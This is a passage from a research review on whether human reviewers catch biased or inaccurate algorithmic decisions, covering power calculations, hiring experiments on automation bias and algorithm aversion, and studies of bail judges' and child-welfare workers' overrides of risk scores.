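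An accurate system can still be unfair, since its few errors may all fall on the same small group. The arithmetic is only a reason not to rely on case-by-case overrides to correct that unfairness. An employer who wants to know how well its own reviewers perform has to measure H and F, which requires some cases with known answers, such as seeded ones.

### Skews that no single case reveals

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified, and a system shortlists 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. It rejects 60 of every 100 people in the second group. If the bias only removes people from the shortlist, a fair system would still have rejected 50 of those 60. A recruiter who opens one of the 60 files at random has a one-in-six chance of seeing someone who was rejected because of the bias. If the decision was close, that person's file may look just like the files of applicants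 a fair system would also have rejected.

She could count outcomes instead. Statisticians commonly ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (the "power" of a test) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. The number of cases this requires in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the gap. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the recruiter needs about 390 cases per group, or 780 altogether. At twenty applicants a week, split evenly between the groups, that will take her 39 weeks. If the gap were 5 points instead of 10, she would need about 1,560 cases per group.

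If an AI system shortlists 36 native speakers and 14 others from 600 and 400 equally qualified applicants, the recruiter cannot tell from that shortlist alone whether the system is biased. An unbiased system would produce a split at least that far from the proportional 30 and 20, in either direction, in about one hiring round in ten. To rule out chance, the recruiter would need results from several rounds and a record of which group each applicant belonged to.

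Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring case in which a tool warns the hiring manager about poor audio and transcription errors, while a technician monitors fairness measures on a dashboard. This division is sensible because the hiring manager could act on a bad recording right away but would need months of cases to notice skewed results.

### Why unfairness is harder to detect than inaccuracy

A reviewer who approves a wrong diagnosis may learn of the error later, when a biopsy shows that the nodule was malignant, but no comparable test shows that a rejection was unfair. Langer and colleagues find signal detection theory straightforward to apply to inaccuracy, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before applying it to unfairness.

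Whether a flagged output is a hit or a false alarm can depend on the definition of fairness. For example, a system might select exactly the qualified applicants from two groups of 100, with 60 qualified people in the first group and 40 in the second. If fairness means that every qualified person has the same chance, all 200 outputs are fine. If it means that both groups have the same selection rate, and the total number of places stays at 100, then ten people selected from the first group should have been rejected and ten rejected from the second should have been selected. A reviewer who flags those twenty outputs is right about all of them under the second definition and wrong about all of them under the first, so her sensitivity to unfairness is undefined until her employer picks a standard.

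*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) also starts from the problem that the usual measures of fairness are incompatible with one another. It presents FairAware, a dashboard that lets people without technical training compare four of these measures for a job-matching system and weigh them as they prefer. Its study of what helps people identify bias involved 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. A tool like this makes the choice between measures visible, but two careful users can still weigh them differently and disagree about whether the same system is biased.

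Legal rules of thumb do not remove the disagreement either. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) uses the "80 percent rule" from American anti-discrimination law, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's as evidence of adverse impact. The shortlist of 36 and 14 fails this rule because the non-native speakers' rate is 58 percent of the native speakers'. Yet the difference is not significant on a conventional statistical test, since chance could easily have produced it.

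It may also be unclear whose standard of fairness applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a company that sells a system for choosing interview candidates and specifies minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of fairness. They ask whether a reviewer at the firm that buys the system would be bound by that test. If nobody can say what the unbiased outcome would have been, it is also hard to show that the system's recommendation misled the reviewer.

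Even with an agreed standard, the reviewer has to work out why somebody was treated badly. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement into two stages: deciding what the just outcome would have been and, if the actual outcome differs, whether group membership was the cause. Reviewers often lack the comparison they need for this. Someone who sees a civil servant being rude to an immigrant may not know how the same official treats everyone else. There may also be other explanations. A landlord who turns down a Muslim applicant, for example, may have chosen someone with better-documented finances.

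A system that has no information about gender or race can still discriminate through a proxy, a feature that correlates with membership of a group. Goyal and colleagues give the examples of postcodes for race, length of credit history for age and university for gender. A reviewer who sees that a system marks down graduates of a particular college can recognise the problem only if she knows that it is a women's college.

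### How well people detected unfair decisions in experiments

Jakob and colleagues directly measured how well people can tell unfair decisions from fair ones. The decisions came from a fictional panel of supervisors, so the results show what people can detect when no AI is involved. In the first of five studies, 247 online participants learned that a company's employees deserved a pay rise if their three performance scores averaged above 3.5. Participants practised until they had predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. They then heard that employees had complained of bias, and reviewed 256 fairly close cases, flagging any that needed further scrutiny. Each case included a name, a portrait, three scores and the panel's decision. A quarter of the decisions were unjust, because the panel had refused half of the deserving women and rewarded half of the undeserving men.

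Reviewers' average sensitivity (d′) was 1.66, and they were slightly reluctant to object (c = 0.15). At these values, they would object to about 75 percent of wrong decisions and about 16 percent of correct ones. The ratio of these rates is about 4.6. When a quarter of decisions are wrong, the ratio must exceed 3 for reversing every decision reviewers object to to reduce the number of errors. Reversing them all would have cut the number of wrong decisions from 64 to about 47. At the same rates, if 5 percent of 1,000 decisions had been wrong, it would have increased the number from 50 to about 168.

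Few reviewers work under such good conditions. The participants had a clear rule for who deserved what, knew about the complaints and could see everyone's gender. In effect, they had to detect a misapplied formula, which is closer to checking accuracy than to most real judgements about fairness. But they were not professionals, and real reviewers may have more information than three scores.

Participants also flagged refusals more readily than awards, whether or not the decision was just. This matters for a recruiter who reads only a shortlist, because everyone on it has been selected, and an undeserved place is easier to overlook than an undeserved rejection. Participants also objected more readily when a woman was refused or a man rewarded, which matches the familiar pattern of pay discrimination. In a second study, some participants saw a panel that favoured women. Their tendency to be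 more suspicious on behalf of women fell to about zero, but it did not reverse in favour of men.

The fourth study is the most relevant to the difference between noticing a wrong output and noticing a skew. The panel assigned trainees to one of two departments of equal standing, and its mistakes followed gender exactly as before. When it made mistakes, it sent women to one department and men to the other. The 240 participants were better at finding individual mistakes than the people judging pay rises had been, with a sensitivity of 2.18, but they hardly noticed the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no gender bias and 4 meant bias in the direction the panel actually showed, their average rating was 2.18. Participants who judged the same skew in pay decisions gave an average of 3.01. Jakob and colleagues suggest that stereotypes help people learn what is happening by directing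 their attention to certain patterns. If so, reviewers will have difficulty noticing a skew that nobody has taught them to expect, such as one against people with cheap microphones.

People can overlook bias even when it is visible in the training data. *Racial bias in AI training data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments in which 769 participants were shown training images for a prototype emotion-recognition system. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias in the images. They generally began to suspect it only when they saw the system misread the emotions of Black people while doing well with white people. Black participants were more likely to see the problem, especially when the images of unhappy people were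 all of Black people. A diverse group of reviewers might therefore notice more bias. However, the participants were members of the public judging training images, and reviewers usually see only a system's outputs.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much harder it is to detect bias when it operates through a proxy. They had 350 people judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with predictions from a system trained to be biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the system marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

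The charts made people more likely to call the system unfair when it used gender, but had no significant effect on their views when it used university. By then, each participant had seen five women and five men, and the system had predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay. A difference of one person is no evidence of a skew, so participants could detect almost nothing from the predictions alone. A chart that showed gender as a reason for refusal could reveal the bias, but when it showed the name of a college, participants had to connect the college with gender themselves. Among people who saw no charts, awareness of the proxy bias rose only after Goyal and colleagues told them both that the system favoured men and which colleges were associated with women.

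Recognising the bias did not lead people to correct it. Participants who saw a chart showing that gender was lowering the scores were more likely to call the system unfair, but they approved fewer women than participants who saw no chart.

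## How reviewers respond to biased recommendations in experiments

Two large experiments tested whether people follow or override biased recommendations. In one, members of the public who screened résumés followed a racially biased system's recommendations almost exactly. In the other, human resources and banking professionals mostly ignored the advice, whether or not the system discriminated. The system's bias still affected the outcomes in both experiments.

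### Measuring the effect of advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation even when it is right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, describes early laboratory studies with seemingly conflicting results. In some, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. In others, lay people gave the same advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person.

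To measure either effect, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the advice, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them before giving it. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries to identify a military target. Participants then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In this design, a person who gives up a right answer for wrong advice shows automation bias, and one who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice shows aversion.

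The reported size of the effect also depends on the denominator. For the pathology experiment described earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) divides the 38 correct estimates that experts gave up by all 560 estimates and reports an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. But experts can make this mistake only when their own estimate is right and the AI's is wrong, so the rate as a share of those cases must have been higher.

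The two hiring experiments compared choices made with advice to choices made without it. Because they did not ask people for an answer to each case before showing the advice, they show how far the advice moved people on average but not which individual decisions it changed.

### A biased system that people copied

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports in full the experiment that Wilson and Caliskan used in their argument about autonomy. The 528 participants lived in the United States and took part online. In each of four rounds, they read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and Wilson and colleagues discarded any round in which a participant picked him. Every remaining selection therefore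 had either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or one white candidate and two non-white candidates.

To make the four qualified candidates equal, the researchers had a language model write work histories and asked 40 other people to rate them. For each job they used the four histories with the most similar ratings, then added names and club memberships that signalled race. All the candidates were men. Eight of the sixteen jobs were high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

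The AI system was simulated, and its recommendations appeared as green ticks and red crosses. Participants saw no advice in the first round. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw:

- neutral advice, which recommended one white and one non-white candidate
- moderately biased advice, which favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had done in a test, or favoured non-white candidates equally often
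- severely biased advice, which recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other

The researchers did not tell participants that the advice might be biased. Participants believed the researchers wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. The researchers analyzed 1,526 of the 2,300 rounds. They excluded 345 because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of a mistake in how often the system recommended each group.

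The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often people selected mostly white candidates. The figures for people are estimates from a statistical model, and the AI's figures for moderate bias are averages over the three racial comparisons.

| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
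| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-white | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

One way to summarise these results is to calculate how much of the gap between people's unaided choices and the system's recommendations disappeared once people saw the advice:

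share passed through = (people with AI − people without AI) / (AI − people without AI)

For high-status jobs and severe pro-white bias, this gives (90.4 − 49.3) / (100 − 49.3), or about 81 percent. The figure is also 81 percent when the severe bias favoured non-white candidates. For low-status jobs, it is about 74 percent when the severe bias favoured white candidates and 67 percent when it favoured non-white candidates.

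People reduced only the severe bias. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the system's recommendations. This is worrying because the moderate pro-white recommendations were the ones modelled on real systems.

By calculation, white candidates got about 63 percent of the interview places. This share is lower than the 90.4 percent figure because every selection included at least one person from each group. With AI, a white candidate had about a 95 percent chance of an interview and a non-white candidate about 55 percent, so the non-white rate was 58 percent of the white rate, which fails the 80 percent rule. Without AI, each had about a 75 percent chance.

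### Participants who thought little of the advice

At the end, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they had been to their decisions. People who rated the quality as poor were still influenced by the recommendations. In this group, severe bias towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs lowered the probability of a mostly white selection by 44.6 percentage points.

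Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes shifted choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias that went against the stereotypes shifted them by 49.3 points. In the stereotypical condition, the system recommended white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones. Wilson and colleagues think this bias may have been more obvious, which would fit Jakob and colleagues' finding that people hardly noticed a gender skew when no stereotype had led them to expect it.

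These analyses were exploratory. People also gave their ratings after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced the ratings. Still, an employer should not rely on a recruiter's claim that she ignores the scores.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. The test estimates how strongly people associate a racial group with high or low status from how quickly they sort words and faces or names. Those who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade press article, reports this as a 13 percent drop in bias and suggests that such tests could help in training.

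The evidence for this is thin. Task order significantly affected how people treated high-status jobs compared with low-status ones (p = 0.006), but none of the pairwise comparisons that would show where the difference lay was significant. People's test scores did not help predict their choices either. Shifting towards candidates who defy a stereotype also differs from resisting AI, because if a system already favours Black candidates for high-status jobs, the same shift would add to its bias.

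### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. Each spent five minutes adding numbers, which represented job performance. Each also decided how much of a 300-point return to give back to someone who had lent them 100 points, which represented repaying a loan.

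The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. A "generic" model for each sector used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in twelve pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Unlike participants in the American experiment, those with an AI knew which kind they were using. Gaudeul and colleagues told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair AI that it would not. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so people using the generic AI could see that a man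 received a plus for being a man.

The professionals could earn more by choosing well. Those in human resources received 4 points for every sum their chosen applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points, and those in banking received whatever the borrower repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

The professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when the system graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the better-graded applicant about 55 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the grades would have chosen that applicant about half the time. By a calculation like the earlier one, roughly a tenth of the strongest recommendations carried over into the professionals' decisions, compared with four-fifths of the severe bias in the American experiment. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for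 that to matter much.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short summary of the study, reports this result but not how rarely they followed either, so a reader could easily think they had followed both.

Ignoring the system's advice cost the professionals money. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the long report on the same experiment, compares the applicants people chose with those the system recommended. Bankers with the generic AI picked borrowers who repaid 109.8 points on average, while the recommended borrowers repaid 119.8. In human resources, the chosen applicants completed 59.9 sums and the recommended ones 64.8. Professionals without AI did not do significantly better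 than chance.

This is algorithm aversion, though the stakes were small. Ten more points earned a banker 43 cents. The models were trained on the same pool of applicants they scored, so their advantage might have been smaller with new applicants. The classic explanation for algorithm aversion, that people lose faith in a system after seeing it fail, does not fit well because the professionals received no feedback between choices. In interviews afterwards, thirteen participants said they were better than AI at judging individual cases and doubted that it could assess soft qualities such as performance in an interview.

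### How weak advice still changed the outcomes

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing them about 54 percent of the time over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI. The effect of the generic AI is less clear. According to the conference paper and the executive summary of the longer report, it introduced a bias against women. The detailed results in the longer report show only that discrimination against men was lower with either AI, and that there was a bias against women among male professionals.

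The results for nationality were less encouraging. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not grade anyone by nationality, but German professionals who used it were still biased against Italians.

Advice that people mostly ignored could still change outcomes, because the professionals' unaided preference for women was only about 4 points above an even split, and even a small influence could cancel it. If a system consistently lowers women's chances by 5 points, 50 fewer women get the job over 1,000 choices between a man and a woman. The reviewer may have rejected nearly half of the system's recommendations and still have passed on some of its bias.

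The professionals did not seem to recognise any of this. They rated the generic AI as fair as the fair AI, even though they had read that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. How much they said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how much they had followed it. As in the American experiment, people could not reliably report how the system had influenced them.

### Following advice that one already agrees with

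Selective adherence means following a recommendation mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. In public administration research, the term goes back to a 2023 paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on officials' use of algorithmic advice. Gaudeul and colleagues cite that paper for the idea that decision-makers give more weight to AI outputs that confirm their biases than to those that contradict them. They also cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in which police officers trusted recommendations that matched their professional intuition.

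If reviewers behave like this, oversight could make decisions worse. A prejudiced reviewer would accept biased outputs that matched her own bias and override fair ones that conflicted with it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that something like this happened in their experiment, writing that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences.

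But another of their results makes this conclusion hard to interpret. Before the choices began, they asked the professionals which characteristics mattered and what type of applicant they preferred. People who said they preferred women chose women more often, and those who said they preferred Italians chose Italians more often. This relationship was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so personal preferences had no more influence when people had AI advice to accept or reject.

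An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Anna and Bruno repeatedly choose between a man and an equally good woman. Without AI, Anna picks the woman 60 percent of the time and Bruno 40 percent. With a system that always recommends the man, these rates each fall by 5 points, to 55 and 35 percent. Bruno now agrees with the system in 65 percent of cases and Anna in 45 percent. He looks like the more selective follower, but the advice changed their decisions by the same amount.

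So agreement with a system does not measure its influence. To show selective adherence in the stronger sense, researchers would have to find that the advice moved Bruno more than Anna. The longer report contains weak evidence of this for gender, since the generic AI moved male professionals towards men more than it moved female professionals. Its account of nationality is inconsistent, because one passage describes a larger shift among Italians and another describes a larger influence on Germans. The experiment is stronger evidence that people keep their prejudices when they use AI than that they choose which advice to follow to suit those prejudices.

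Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a less obvious danger, taken from the economist T. A. Khan (2023), that a fair and accurate AI might help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely. Suppose the quality of a woman's work would be 7 and a man's 6, and the employer will hire the woman only if she is at least 2 points better. An employer who has to guess might overestimate the gap, putting her at 8 and him at 5, and hire her. With an accurate AI, the employer learns that the gap is only 1 and hires the man.

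The experiment showed no sign that AI increased people's discrimination, because their preferences affected their decisions about equally with and without it. However, this was a weak test, because participants barely used the AI's recommendations, which therefore had little chance to increase discrimination.

### Why the two experiments differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The American and European experiments differed in most of these respects, so no single comparison can isolate a cause, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

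One experiment used members of the public and the other used professionals, who may be more confident in their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues also found a difference between groups in their military study, where cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of people of similar age and education. They think military training and exposure to AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The European professionals were not better calibrated, since they rejected advice that would have improved their results. Professionals do not always resist AI, however, and in Dell'Acqua's study experienced recruiters put in less effort when they had a better AI.

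The American participants received a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. Copying the ticks was the easiest way to finish. The Europeans' pay depended on their choices, which may have made them think harder about each pair. But they would have followed the AI more if they had only wanted to earn as much as possible.

The American participants also had only four minutes per round, and this time pressure may have affected their decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that time pressure in the pathology experiment left the rate of automation bias unchanged at about 7 percent but made the resulting errors larger.

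The most important difference is probably how similar the candidates were. In the American experiment, the qualified candidates were so similar that the advice may mostly have broken ties. In Europe, applicants could differ in age, education, income and interview score as well as gender and nationality. The professionals had just stated their preferences on each of these, so they had something to weigh against the advice.

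If this is right, the 81 percent is probably too high for decisions between clearly unequal candidates, but it may still be realistic when candidates are similar. An employer with hundreds of applicants will have many who are about equally good, and a biased system can determine which of them get an interview without any single choice looking wrong.

**Disclosure.** Only the European participants knew that their system might discriminate. The warning was meant to make them follow the generic AI less than the fair one, but they did not. Hearing about discrimination may have made them wary of both systems. The experiment could not test this, because everyone who used an AI had heard about the issue.

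Noticing the bias themselves may influence reviewers more than a general warning. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which a system favoured either German or Turkish candidates, and people relied on its recommendations less once they noticed the bias. But reviewers who notice bias may still not think it is their job to object. The professionals interviewed after the European experiment put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

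An experiment would settle much of this if it gave the same professionals both equal and unequal candidates, with and without a warning. For now, an employer cannot use either result to estimate how much bias its own recruiters would let through.

### Recruiters at work

No direct replication of the American experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, but *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) offers new evidence from working recruiters. It covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter draws up a list of people to contact from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, an AI system has suggested candidates at the start. The recruiter can look through these suggestions first or go straight to searching the database.

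Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified men and women were selected. The AI's suggestions were the least fair, and the lists that recruiters compiled alone were fairer. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

This looks like the opposite of the American experiment's result, but the recruiters' task was very different. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters had less opportunity to act on their own gender preferences. They could also add people the AI had not suggested. The participants who screened résumés had to choose from the same five candidates the system had assessed, and could correct its bias only by rejecting its advice.

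In the Danish study, recruiters decided when to use the AI's suggestions, often according to the job's difficulty or industry, so the vacancies with and without AI help may have differed from the start. The result therefore does not prove that combining people and AI made the lists fairer. Still, it is a reason not to assume that human review always passes bias on, especially when the reviewer can search for alternatives.

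AI may also influence recruiters before they see any recommendation. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, who believed they had the final say over whom to hire. Yet some used generative AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Recruiters can reject an explicit recommendation against a candidate, but they may not think of a summary as advice.

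## What overrides do in courts, welfare offices and clinics

In the American hiring experiment, people went along with a severely biased system about nine times in ten. Officials who use risk scores at work depart from them much more often. Researchers have most closely studied judges who decide whether to release people before trial and child-welfare workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tools in these studies are simple by current standards. They add up points for facts such as earlier convictions or use a basic statistical model. The records in the studies end in 2022 or earlier.

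### How often reviewers override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, rejecting more than half of those to detain but only about one in eight of those to release.

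In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from an experiment with one judge, who saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 948 cases chosen at random. The judge overrode it in 232 of those cases, or 24 percent.

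Some reviewers often override recommendations based on risk scores. A 2011 Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but the median judge granted it to only 37 percent of them, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* (2018). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare tool labelled investigation "mandatory" for the highest-scoring reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers declined to investigate about a third of these, although each refusal required a supervisor's approval.

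| System | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Detain | 54% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Release | 12% |
| Dane County, bail | Cash bail | 48% |
| Dane County, bail | Signature bond | 11% |
| Kentucky, bail (median judge) | No money bail | 63% |
| Allegheny County, child welfare | Investigate | 34% |

Reviewers often reach the same decision as a system on their own, so a low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping. In the 943 Dane County cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision matched it 70 percent of the time. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. An office that overrides 1 percent of outputs may have a system that is right 99 percent of the time and reviewers who catch every mistake.

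### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Bail courts have trouble finding out which decisions were wrong, because they can see when a released defendant misses court but not whether a detained defendant would have turned up.

Angelova and colleagues got around this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released

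Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again. Keeping the release rate equal matters because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct, even if she predicts it well.

The second rate cannot be observed directly, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and their results nearly show how that whole group would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone in the group.

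On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. With 83 percent of defendants released, that is about 20 more people per 1,000 defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The journal version of the study also reports that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

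The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified its best reviewers by counting overrides. The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

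Arrests may be a poor measure of behaviour. If the police arrest members of some groups more readily, a judge who allows for this may look inaccurate. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because Angelova and colleagues found much the same when they counted only missed court dates. Their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were good.

Seeing the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly change how accurately the judge in Dane County decided, but the algorithm alone would have done worse. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail. The experiment never let the algorithm decide by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have achieved in the cases where the outcome was unknown. They also tested a large language model available in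 2024, which did worse than the judge too, though newer models might not.

These two findings may be compatible. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without the algorithm, it recommended cash bail in about 36 percent and the judge imposed bail in 25 percent. An algorithm can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted this harshness against the algorithm, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed it by matching the release rates. The Dane County results also come from interim data on one judge, so they cannot show how much judges vary, and this judge may have been unusually good. The project's first report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), described the study as the first randomised trial of such scores with a real judge.

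Research on doctors is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors did no better than chance. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline does not fit. Both studies concern written guidelines rather than AI outputs, but the reviewer faces the same problem.

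Doctors can also override too little. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

### What child-welfare workers did with faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool for its hotline workers that summarised hundreds of items in a family's records as a score from 1 to 20. A software fault then caused some of these items to register as zero, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. This accidentally tested the workers, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

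Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers later opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores whom they visited, compared with 15 percent of the other families they visited in that range. Workers also corrected some scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled so by mistake. They were less successful at correcting overestimates lower down the scale.

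This pattern does not show that the workers noticed the fault, because the family's records were still correct and anyone who read them and ignored the score would have produced it too. But the workers did not ignore the score altogether. After the county introduced the tool, the share of reports investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among those it should have labelled mandatory. The score seems to have influenced the workers without replacing their own reading of the records.

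The study is weaker evidence that reviewers can correct bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the workers' decisions against the score the tool should have displayed, and a correctly calculated score can still be unfair. For example, this tool used records of contact with public services, which may count against families who have asked for help. Workers whose decisions matched the correct score would have reproduced any such bias.

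De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did so well. The workers heard the telephone call, which the tool could not take into account. They had access to the original records and time to read them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and they had the authority to disregard the score, though they needed a supervisor's approval to disregard the highest scores. The study could not separate the effects of these advantages or show whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well.

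A more recent trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence that such advantages help. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, followed 4,681 children reported to a large county's child-protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. The agency's teams could see a risk score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, without using the new allegation.

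Children in the families with visible scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The agency did not investigate more families overall, and Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams made better choices about which families to investigate.

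The teams did not do this by following the score. They were hardly more likely to investigate a family with a high score than one with a low score, whether or not they could see the score. Their discussion notes suggest that when they had the score, they no longer needed to piece together the family's history and paid more attention to what had changed. For instance, another visit would achieve little if a family with a long record had recently been investigated. An evaluator who measured only how closely decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the tool was useless.

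Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to calculate the algorithm's results because the agency could not legally let it decide.

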